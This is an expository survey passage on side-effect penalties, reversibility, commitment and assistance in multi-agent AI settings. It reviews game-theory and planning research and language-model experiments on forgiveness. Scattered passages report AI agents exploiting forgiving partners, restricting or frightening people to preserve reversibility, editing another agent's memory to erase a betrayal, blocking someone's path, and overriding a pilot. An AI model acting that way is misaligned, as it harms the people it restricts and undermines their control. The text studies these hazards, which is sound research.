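k < ½ × (h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε))

Here ε is the chance that a move comes out wrong, and pʰ is the observer's prior probability that the partner meant to cooperate in all h rounds rather than defect in all of them. Suppose ε is 5%. If the partner defects in the only round so far, the observer should forgive only if p is above 0.95. If the record also includes one cooperative round, the threshold falls to 0.71, and with two it falls to 0.37. Memory can therefore help an offender, because a record of cooperation makes it more likely that the defection was a mistake. However, an observer who follows this rule will forgive too readily if the partner might cooperate for a while in order to exploit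 the observer later, since the rule doesn't account for that possibility.

### Do memories belong to the state?

A modeller could include the players' memories in the state, which would then contain the full history of the game. Because a history only gets longer, no earlier state could recur, and cooperating would be as irreversible as defecting. A penalty based on this definition would apply equally to betrayal and kindness, since either one rules out every history in which it didn't happen. If the modeller leaves memories out, every act in the game is reversible, and the definition doesn't account for the 16 points lost against grim trigger.

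There is a middle course, which is to treat two histories as the same if the other players would behave alike after both, whatever the agent does next. In symbols, let σ be another player's strategy. Histories h and h′ are equivalent if

σ(h followed by c) = σ(h′ followed by c)

for every continuation c and every other player. An agent has undone an act when it has brought about a history equivalent to the one before the act.

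Game theorists already group histories this way to describe strategies compactly. In an example from *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010), two tit-for-tat players behave the same after two rounds of mutual cooperation as after three rounds in which one defects, the other retaliates, and both then cooperate. On the middle course, those three rounds undo the defection, although both players remember it.

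Reachability then gives sensible answers. A tit-for-tat partner has two possible dispositions, to cooperate next or to defect next, and one cooperative move is enough to change the second into the first. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the earlier disposition is 0.9. A grim-trigger partner has the same two dispositions, but nothing changes the second back into the first, so the reachability is 0. The measure doesn't include how many points each player loses before cooperation resumes. The exploited player behaves as before but still has 1.2 fewer points.

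The agent has to know how others would respond to events that haven't happened, which is difficult in practice. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat look identical until someone defects. The agent can find out which one it faces only by defecting, and if the partner is playing grim trigger, it is then too late to restore cooperation.

The designer also has to decide which behaviour counts. A partner may cooperate again in the game but no longer lend the other player a car. If the designer counts the partner's answer to "what happened in the first round?", no two histories with different first rounds are equivalent, and once again nothing can be undone. Mistakes cause a similar problem. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) describes a procedure that merges states leading to the same future, and notes that the merged version generally loses information about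 mistaken moves. A contrite player needs this information to know whether its own last defection was an offence or a fair punishment.

The most serious objection is that an agent can also make histories equivalent by taking away other people's ability to respond. If it disables the partner's "defect" button, the partner will behave the same way after a betrayal as after a kindness. Frightening the partner into cooperating has the same effect. An agent rewarded for keeping its acts reversible in this sense would therefore have a reason to restrict others, unless the designer protects their options separately.

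*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as reversible if an authorized supervisor can withdraw one of the group's collective abilities, keep it withdrawn and later restore useful cooperation. Under this definition, too, the agents may keep what they have learned.

### How language models treat a partner who defected

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to test how language models respond to a betrayal. The models they tested are now several generations old. A player scored 8 when both cooperated and 10 for exploiting a cooperating partner. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that first defection, and changing the wording of the task made little difference.

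GPT-4 got 10 points instead of 8 by continuing to defect, because the partner never retaliated. When the researchers told it beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which suggests that what looks like a grudge is more exploitation than resentment. When they told it that the partner sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again, even though the partner's record was the same.

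Some other models of that period were more lenient. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. But Llama 3 exploited any opponent who didn't always cooperate.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round, and from the answers they inferred a strategy. This makes it possible to work out how a partner who had defected once could restore cooperation:

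- GPT-4o played grim trigger, so the partner could never restore it.
- Claude Sonnet 4 retaliated once and then cooperated whatever the partner had done in the meantime.
- Llama 3.3 overlooked the defection in 13 of 50 trials. It also cooperated in 49 of 50 after exploiting the partner, so it usually retaliated for only one round.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played a version of Pavlov. If the partner responded to its retaliation by cooperating, it almost always kept defecting. If the partner defected too, it cooperated next in 21 of 50 trials.

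A contrite partner would therefore do well with Claude but badly with Gemini, because the better way to restore cooperation with Gemini starts with another defection. Claude's strategy has two weaknesses. Two copies of it would take turns exploiting each other after a single mistake, as tit-for-tat players do. And a partner who always defected would get payoffs of 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which have a discounted total of about 31 with γ = 0.9, slightly more than from cooperating.

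Small changes to the instructions also changed the inferred strategies. When the researchers replaced "several rounds" with a stated probability that the game would end, Llama switched to grim trigger. When they showed the models the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since, so the partner's defection took longer to undo.

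Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% and 0.3% of the time, and Affonso classed it as a grudge-holder whose play was consistent with grim trigger. But a tit-for-tat player would also cooperate 0% of the time after a defection, and it would forgive as soon as its partner cooperated. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the model responds when a partner defects and then goes back to cooperating. Llama 3.3 cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated in Affonso's study, whereas it always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' first experiment. A model's readiness to forgive seems to depend heavily on how researchers present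 the game.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, let models apologise. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose its next move. The scores were penalties, which were 0 and 10 when one player had exploited the other.

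GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after exploiting the other copy, and then nearly always cooperated. The exploited copy cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of cases after apologising and 41% when it hadn't apologised. Mistral Large 3 often apologised after being exploited, and then usually defected.

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of the other copy's penalty. The next table covers 30 trials per model in which one copy had exploited the other.

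| Model | Trials with compensation | Average compensation | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

On average, Gemini's compensation left both copies with a penalty of 5. With Claude, mutual cooperation was more common after an apology without compensation (9 of 16 trials). The models chose when to compensate, so the results don't show that compensation caused what followed. Each trial also ended after one more move, so a model that broke its promise faced no consequences.

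Some models' choices depended on more than the last round. When Ufeoshi and colleagues also described an earlier round, Claude apologised for exploiting its partner about 70% of the time if both had apologised before, but only 23% if it alone had. The influence of such a history can still fade quickly. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

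Others can edit a language model's memory in a way they can't edit a person's. In these experiments, a model's memory of the game is text that the researchers supply, so they can remove a defection by leaving out a line. They can also change the model's disposition. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activations towards forgiveness, which raised its rated forgiveness in every game tested. Steering away from forgiveness was less reliable and sometimes raised the ratings too. An agent with access to another's records or activations could betray it and then remove the consequences, and on the middle course this would count as undoing the betrayal.

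### When an act works because it can't be undone

Others respond to what an agent can still take back, as well as to what it has already done. A *commitment* is a step that limits an agent's own later choices so that others can rely on what it will do. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of slides on a 1980 article by the economist Avinash Dixit, credits Thomas Schelling with the point that a costly threat can be credible. It credits Michael Spence with the idea that a firm can commit itself through an irrevocable investment.

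Dixit (1979), in a working paper for that article, studied an established firm facing a possible rival. The firm's decisions before the rival enters can influence what the rival expects to happen afterwards.

The firm earns 10 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the firm can share the market, which gives the firm 4 and the rival 2. Or it can flood the market with goods, which brings in 5 but requires extra machinery costing 3. The firm is then left with 2, and the rival loses 2. The firm can threaten to flood the market, but the rival enters anyway because it knows the firm would rather have 4 than 2.

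Now suppose the firm buys the machinery beforehand and can't resell it. It has spent the 3 whatever happens next, so sharing the market leaves it with 4 − 3 = 1, while flooding the market leaves it with 5 − 3 = 2. The rival can expect the firm to flood the market, so it stays out. With the market to itself, the firm uses the machinery to earn 11 instead of 10, and keeps 11 − 3 = 8 after paying for it.

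| Machinery | Firm's profit if it shares the market | Firm's profit if it floods the market | What the rival does | Firm's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought beforehand | 4 | 2 | Enters | 4 |
| Bought, no resale | 1 | 2 | Stays out | 8 |
| Bought, full refund | 4 | 2 | Enters | 4 |

With a full refund, the firm would return the machinery as soon as the rival entered, and the rival knows this. With a partial refund of r, returning the machinery and sharing the market gives the firm 1 + r, so the investment deters the rival only if r is less than 1. The machinery is the same in both cases, and the rival's decision depends entirely on how much of its money the firm can get back.

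An irreversible step isn't enough if the threat behind it is still empty. Spence had shown that firms would hold idle capacity to deter rivals. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced this result to a solution that wasn't subgame-perfect, meaning it relied on threats the firm would have no reason to carry out. In the example, the threat works because flooding the market is the firm's better choice once it owns the machines.

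An agent known to keep everything reversible can't make this kind of threat. If it ran the firm, it would buy only machinery it could return, and the rival would enter. This is bad for the firm but leaves the rival free to compete. In the restaurant example, the agent restricted another person to preserve an earlier state, but here a preference for reversibility removes a means of restricting someone.

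The same preference also lets a rival that commits first count on the agent to back down. Ramey, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, found a similar result in a version of Dixit's model where firms can avoid some of their fixed costs. The entrant can then commit to a large capacity and drive the established firm out of the market, and its advantage grows as those avoidable costs rise. Similarly, people in a narrow corridor have no reason to make room for a robot that they know will always reverse.

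An agent that makes only reversible moves also has trouble making promises. Suppose two players meet for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and each deposits more than 2 points, which they lose if they defect. Cooperating is then the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. But if a player can withdraw the deposit before the moves, the other player has no reason to rely on it. Such an agent therefore can't offer a binding deposit, even when everyone involved would want it to.

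Other people's memories can partly replace the deposit. An agent that defects against a partner who plays grim trigger gains 2 points in the current round but loses 18 in later ones. An agent that never binds itself can therefore still be trustworthy to people who will meet it again and remember what it did. It has nothing comparable to lose with strangers it will meet only once.

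## The shared workshop and the oil trail: counting other agents' options

Unlike a partner in a repeated game, people who use a kitchen or workshop after a robot has left usually can't punish it for defecting. The designer therefore has to give the robot some other reason to leave the place usable. The penalties from the sushi experiment don't do this reliably, because relative reachability and attainable utility measure only what the robot itself could still reach or earn.

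Suppose a tall robot takes salt from a low shelf and puts it back on the top one. The robot can fetch it in one step from either shelf, so with γ = 0.9, its reachability of holding the salt stays at 0.9. A shorter person needs an extra step to get a stool, so their reachability falls from 0.9 to 0.81. For someone who can't climb a stool, it falls to 0. A penalty for losses in the robot's own reachability is 0 in both cases.

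In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested a similar case and three others in a simulated kitchen. They compared a robot with no extra reward, a robot rewarded for how well it could do the next task itself, and a robot rewarded for how well the next person could do it. Each cell below gives the robot's extra steps, then the next person's.

| Situation | No extra reward | Considers its own abilities | Considers the next person |
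|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next person has an allergy to peanuts | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next person is short and needs salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next person needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut case, wiping the kitchen takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. If the robot considers only its own abilities, it just wipes, because it has no allergies and could still cook there again. That leaves the next person, who is allergic to peanuts, unable to cook there.

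### Rewarding an agent for what others can do next

*Be Considerate* uses the method that the cupboard experiments later adapted for people who can't see everything. In both, the robot gets α₁ times its ordinary reward on every step, plus an extra term on the last one. In *Be Considerate*, that term is γ · α₂ · F(s′), where s′ is the state the robot leaves behind and F measures how good that state is for the others, who then act according to fixed policies. The robot has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). These functions may belong to different people or represent different things one person might want. F can take several forms, and the worst-off version comes from an earlier paper with the same main title by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021).

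| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected | Σ over V of P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
| No worse than before | Σ over V of P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |
| Worst-off | the lowest, over agents i, of αᵢ · Σ over j of P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′) |

Here s₀ is the starting state. In the last row, each agent i has its own list of possible value functions Vᵢⱼ and its own coefficient αᵢ, which replaces α₂.

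Suppose a robot has used a hammer that Ann, Ben and Carl are equally likely to need next. Whoever needs it loses 1 point for each step they take to reach it. The robot can leave the hammer in one of three places.

| Place | Steps for Ann, Ben, Carl | Average | Longest walk | Average with no credit for shortening a walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Near Ann and Ben | 1, 1, 6 | 2.67 | 6 | 4.67 |
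| In the middle | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |

The expected version puts the hammer near Ann and Ben, the worst-case version puts it in the middle, and the no-worse-than-before version leaves it where it started. The same pattern appeared with six agents who all wanted to play with a doll. A robot that considered only its own abilities left the doll at its own entrance, where it would be handy if the robot came back.

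The worst-case and worst-off versions give the same result for the hammer but differ when the robot is unsure what someone wants. If there is a 1% chance that Carl needs a ladder, the worst-case version gives that possibility as much weight as if it were certain, while the worst-off version first averages over everything Carl might want.

The no-worse-than-before version doesn't require the robot to put things back. V is a person's total prospects, so the robot can lose Ann's hammer if it compensates her with enough ready-cut wood.

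A robot that expects the extra term to be negative might avoid it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that, for the expected version, never finishing can't be the best policy if γ = 1, every step has a negative reward and the robot can finish from any state.

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. If α₂ = 0, the robot ignores everyone else, and if α₁ = 0, it ignores its own task reward. A negative α₂ would make it try to harm others. A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In one experiment that does this, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the garden. The robot is agent 1, and its coefficient for agent 3 is 1 throughout.

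- With a coefficient of 0 for agent 2, the robot walks through the garden.
- With a coefficient of 1, it walks around.
- With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, and agent 3 has to walk around too.

The fence is worth building only if the robot's coefficient for agent 2 is high. It saves agent 2 from losing 20 points, which the robot counts as 200 at a coefficient of 10 but only 20 at a coefficient of 1. The break-even coefficient is 2.5, or slightly more because the robot also counts agent 3's detour. A robot that cares enough about one person's garden will therefore restrict another person, even one it cares about as much as itself. Most people would accept a fence around a garden, but the robot would build the same fence across a public footpath if people using it upset agent 2 as much.

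### One key for two workers

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran their main experiment in Craft-World, a gridworld that imitates the game Minecraft. A worker makes a box by collecting wood and a hammer and taking them to a factory. The factory has only one key, which can hang in either of two places. A worker loses a point for each step. The robot makes a box and leaves, and then a second worker tries to make one.

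With α₂ = 0, the robot walks out with the key, so the second worker can't make a box. With a small positive α₂, it hangs the key up on its way out, which reduces its own reward little or not at all. As α₂ rises further, the robot also carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second worker. The robot loses more reward by doing this than the worker gains, so their average reward falls. With γ = 1 and equal coefficients, the robot is already maximizing the sum of the two rewards, so raising α₂ beyond that point can't increase the sum.

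A reward that depends only on the final state misses harm done along the way. In an example from the 2021 paper, a worker takes a tool from the shed, finishes with it early and carries it around for the rest of the shift. If the worker returns it at the end, the shed is exactly as it was, but anyone who needed the tool that afternoon had to wait. For agents that act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore give the robot a share of the others' rewards at every step:

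r′ = α₁ · r + Σ over agents i of αᵢ · (the expected reward of agent i on this step)

This was tested in Craft-World with both workers present and α₁ = 1. The second worker follows a script: it takes the key if it is there, and otherwise collects its materials and waits for the robot to return the key. If the key never comes back, the second worker loses 100 points.

| α₂ | What the robot does | Robot's reward | Second worker's reward | Total |
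|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits for the second worker to use the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The robot loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second worker 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting is worthwhile only once α₂ exceeds 1, because the robot loses 8 points and saves the second worker 8.

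Encouragingly, even this little concern for others prevents the worst outcome, but the 1/90 threshold depends on the units of reward. If the second worker's rewards were all a hundred times smaller, returning the key would save only 0.9 points, and the robot would keep it unless α₂ exceeded 1.11. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no good way to put different people's rewards on one scale. The second worker also follows a script, so they cannot react to what the robot does. A real colleague who had waited all afternoon for the key might take it first the next day and keep it.

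A designer can avoid some of the difficulty with units by counting what people can do instead of how much they gain. In another experiment, the robot must return a mailroom key to one of three places, and the extra reward is α₂ times the probability that the next colleague can reach it. The nearest place is in a room open to two of five colleagues, the next is in a room open to four, and the farthest is in a common area. The robot chose the nearest place with α₂ = 1, the room open to four with α₂ = 5, and the common area with α₂ = 25. Each colleague who can reach the key adds a fifth of α₂ to the reward, so with α₂ = 25, the robot will walk at most five more steps for the one who can't enter either room.

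### An oil trail across the animals' paths

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues counted other agents' options in automated planning. The state is a list of facts that are true or false, and the facts that can change are called *fluents*. In their example, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

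The researchers define three ways to limit side effects:

- A *fluent-preserving* plan changes as few facts as possible apart from those the goal calls for.
- A *goal-preserving* plan minimizes the number of goals that other agents could reach before and can't reach afterwards.
- A *plan-preserving* plan minimizes the number of other agents' existing plans that no longer work.

The last term comes from an earlier workshop paper by Klassen and McIlraith, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. The 2022 paper uses policies instead of plans, so that an agent can start partway through, and calls the result *policy-preserving*. The last two definitions also allow weights. For goals, the score to minimize is

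Σ over goals g and agents i of w(g, i) · [agent i can no longer reach g]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

| What the truck does | Facts changed | Goals still reachable | Original plans that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an ordinary plan | 17 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Changes as few facts as possible | 13 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Clears the way to the tree and the wood | At least 13 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
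| Clears the way to the tree and the fountain | At least 13 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The fluent-preserving plan leaves less oil behind but still blocks every goal, because a clean square counts the same whether or not an animal needs it. Clearing the way to the tree and the fountain is goal-preserving but not plan-preserving, because the raccoon has to find a new route. To keep all three goals reachable, the truck would have to clean four squares.

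An agent that loses a goal loses every plan for it, but it can lose a plan and keep the goal. The difference matters for agents that can't easily replan. If the raccoon doesn't know about the oil, or gives up when its usual path is blocked, it never reaches the fountain even though a route exists. The person who opened only one cupboard had the same problem.

Klassen and colleagues also tested their methods on three standard planning puzzles, chosen because agents in them can get in each other's way. The next table totals their results for ten problems, leaving out two that only add irrelevant objects to another problem.

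| Type of plan | Other agents' policies that stopped working, of 52 | Other agents' goals made unreachable, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | 11 | Not reported |
| Goal-preserving | Not reported | 1 |

This is good evidence that a planner can avoid disrupting other agents' policies if it knows what they are. The evidence about goals is thinner, since three of the six lost goals come from the truck example. In one puzzle, the ordinary plan left a goal reachable but the fluent-preserving plan did not, so staying close to the starting state can do more harm than ignoring side effects. Goal-preserving planning was also much slower, taking between 14 and 97 seconds per problem compared with about half a second for ordinary planning, because the planner also has to find a way for each of the other agents to reach its goal.

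### What the resets hide

To find out which goals are still reachable, the planner saves the state in which the truck finishes and restores it before each new attempt. The beaver tries to reach the tree, then the wood, and then the raccoon takes its turn. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) note in their slides that this method covers only the very next goal and ignores the effects other agents may have on each other.

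Suppose there are two eggs in the fridge, and two flatmates each want a one-egg omelette. A robot uses one of the eggs. The planner checks each flatmate's goal separately, putting the remaining egg back after the first omelette. Both flatmates succeed, so the robot's plan counts as having no goal side effects, even though in a real kitchen the remaining egg is enough for only one of them.

A designer could add the goal "both flatmates have eaten" and let the planner use both flatmates' actions to reach it. But ten flatmates can form 1,023 groups, and each group may have its own goals. The designer would also have to decide whether flatmates who could share the eggs would actually do so.

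The definitions also use the starting state as their baseline, which is safe here only because nobody else acts while the truck is driving. If the beaver could carry off the wood meanwhile, the truck would have the same kind of reason to stop it as the agent in the restaurant had to take the sushi. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover agents acting at the same time as the truck. They also warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list may disrupt other goals that nobody thought to include.

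### Should every option count the same?

Unless the designer chooses other weights, each goal on the list counts as one. Economists have studied the same way of measuring freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to what they call the "naive" principle of counting options. The axioms apply to a ranking of sets of options by how much freedom they offer:

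- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- Having two different options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
- If the same new option is added to two sets, their order doesn't change.

Suppose one person can travel by train or in a red car, and another can travel in a blue car or the same red car. By the first axiom, "train only" and "blue car only" offer equal freedom. By the third, adding the red car to both doesn't change that, so the two people are equally free. Replacing one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The second axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

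The usual objection is that a choice between two cars that differ only in colour is hardly a choice. The third axiom seems to be at fault, because the option of a red car adds much more choice when the only other option is a train than when it is a blue car. The list of goals for the truck has the same weakness. If the designer split "reach the tree" into "reach the tree from the left" and "reach the tree from the right", the tree would count twice.

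Weights can correct for this, but then the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, clearing the way to the tree and the wood is as good as clearing the way to the tree and the fountain. Other weights can favor either choice.

| Weights for tree, wood and fountain | Total kept by clearing tree and wood | Total kept by clearing tree and fountain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
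| Tree and wood treated as near-duplicates: 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Probability of being the next goal: 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Klassen and colleagues suggest using either the probability that an agent will want a goal or the importance of keeping it available. These can conflict. Hardly anyone uses a fire exit on a given day, so a robot that goes by probability might block it with boxes to keep the coffee machine accessible. Importance is the better guide here, but someone has to judge it.

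Sets can also be ranked by what people might want from them. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) compares counting with rankings based on one preference or several. With one known preference, a set is worth as much as its best option. With several possible preferences, one set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good according to every one of them. A second car of the same quality then adds nothing unless someone might care about its colour. But many pairs of sets can't be ranked, because one is better for some preferences and the other for the rest. The expected version of *Be Considerate* avoids this by giving each possible preference a probability, but this requires comparing amounts of value.

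All of these rankings take each person's options as given, but those options are hard to determine when people share things. In Craft-World, whether a worker can make a box depends on whether the other worker returns the key. Both workers have this option if we assume that others help, but if we assume that others oppose them, each has it only once they hold the key.

### Non-obstruction

Turner, who posed the problem of the pushed vase, later proposed a criterion called *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't make a person less able to achieve any of them. For every goal P in the set,

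V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

where V_P is how well the person would do at P if P were their goal and they acted accordingly. This resembles the comparison of effective freedom, applied to the world with the AI and the world without it.

Suppose a person in the workshop might want a box, a birdhouse or a bench, and could score 5 out of 10 on any of them when working alone. An AI that turns all the wood into boxes raises the box score to 10 and lowers the other two to 0, which is ideal if the person wants a box but obstructs them otherwise. An AI that sharpens the tools and then stops might raise all three scores to 6, so it doesn't obstruct the person, even though it doesn't know which one they want.

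V_P depends on what the person would actually do, including their mistakes, so an AI that hid the hammer would lower the scores even if the person could in principle walk straight to it. The criterion also detects some kinds of manipulation. If someone ends up buying blue shoes whatever they originally wanted, the adviser has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had.

Turner meant the criterion to explain why people want AI systems that accept correction and don't manipulate anyone. He didn't mean it as a rule for an AI to follow, since nobody can calculate what a person would do for every goal they might have had. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analysed non-obstruction alongside a stricter-sounding property, "shutdown instructability". They proved that this property implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the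 user.

The set of goals can't include everything, because any irreversible action makes some goal unreachable, and switching on any AI defeats the goal of never having one. Someone also has to decide whether to include goals such as torture. Choosing the set is less demanding than specifying exactly what people want, but it still requires judging which goals deserve protection.

The comparison with "off" has the usual faults of an inaction baseline. If a different AI would have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone counts as obstructing no one. Turner acknowledged this, and also that a harmless AI could count as obstructive if switching it on set off a disaster through a long chain of accidents.

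A critic objected that non-obstruction rules out good trades. Suppose someone can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. If it tells them, they will switch, and V_Q will fall by 1%. A strictly non-obstructive AI must therefore withhold the better plan, although almost anyone in that position would want to know about it.

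Turner suggested allowing a small margin, such as requiring each goal to keep at least 98% of its value. The critic agreed that this would handle the likely cases. But small losses add up across many AI systems. If each is compared with the world just before someone switched it on, 35 in a row could reduce a goal to 0.98^35, or about 49%, of its original value without any exceeding its margin. Turner also accepted that a group of non-obstructive systems could together push the world in a bad direction.

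The definition refers to only one person. If the AI sharpens Ann's tools and she then uses up the wood before Ben arrives, the AI has obstructed none of her goals. It counts as obstructing Ben's goals only if the designer included them in the set.

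## The assistant, its user and a bystander: when one person's options cost another's

A hospital robot that fetches things for a nurse also moves among patients and other staff. Pushing a trolley out of the nurse's way can make her work easier but trap a patient in a room. The nurse is the robot's *user*, and the patient is a *bystander*, someone affected by an assistant that serves another person.

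Researchers have built several assistants that try to widen a user's options without knowing what the user wants. The designer of such an assistant doesn't have to list anyone's goals, but does need a way to measure options.

### Options measured in bits

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much an agent's own actions influence which future states come about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later, as though the agent were sending messages to its own future. For an agent that sees the whole state, this is

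E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present state, A is the sequence of actions over the next few steps, S′ is the state afterwards, and p gives the probability of choosing each sequence. I is the *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the actions tells us about the resulting state:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and H(S′ | A) is what remains once they know. Empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and the agent's choice determines which one occurs.

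In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Suppose someone stands in a hall with four rooms around it, each one step away. In one step they can stay put or enter any room, so they can reach five states and their empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. An assistant then pushes boxes in front of two of the doors. The person can still reach those rooms in two steps by going through the other two rooms. But in one step they can now reach only three states, so their empowerment falls to 1.58 bits.

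Every room is still reachable, so with γ = 1 a reachability measure shows no loss. Empowerment fell because it covers only a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. With a horizon of two steps, the person has five possible outcomes with or without the boxes, so empowerment does not fall.

Chance can also reduce empowerment while everything stays reachable. Someone who can choose between two doors has 1 bit of empowerment. If the crowd sweeps them through the other door a quarter of the time, they have 0.19 bits. If it does so half the time, they have 0 bits, because they are equally likely to end up in either room whichever door they choose.

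### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added the user's empowerment to an assistant's reward in *AvE*. In their gridworld, a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks wants to reach a square unknown to the assistant, which can move the blocks. They placed the person in the centre of the grid and compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

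| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this mistake, though the person took longer to reach the goal.

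Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot's help. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. But when the researchers gave that substitute too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used simpler measures, such as the number of states another agent might be in after a few steps. Their helper learned to hold a door open for another agent, the leader. In another layout, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, the helper stood in the entrance to keep the leader out, because the leader would have few options in the corridor. With a longer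 horizon, the helper stayed out of the way.

In a game of tag, three such helpers learned to hold off the pursuers so that the leader had more ways to escape. They did better than helpers that received the leader's reward. Restricting the pursuers was the point of this game, but the helpers' reward does not distinguish a pursuer from a passer-by in the leader's way.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the user's actual behaviour rather than its highest possible value. They estimate it with neural networks, which makes it practical in larger worlds. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues.

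They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward, averaged over the person's possible goals, if those goals cover the states evenly, every state can be reached and the horizon is long enough. The person can still do worse on a particular goal. In their example, having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that discourages them from having children.

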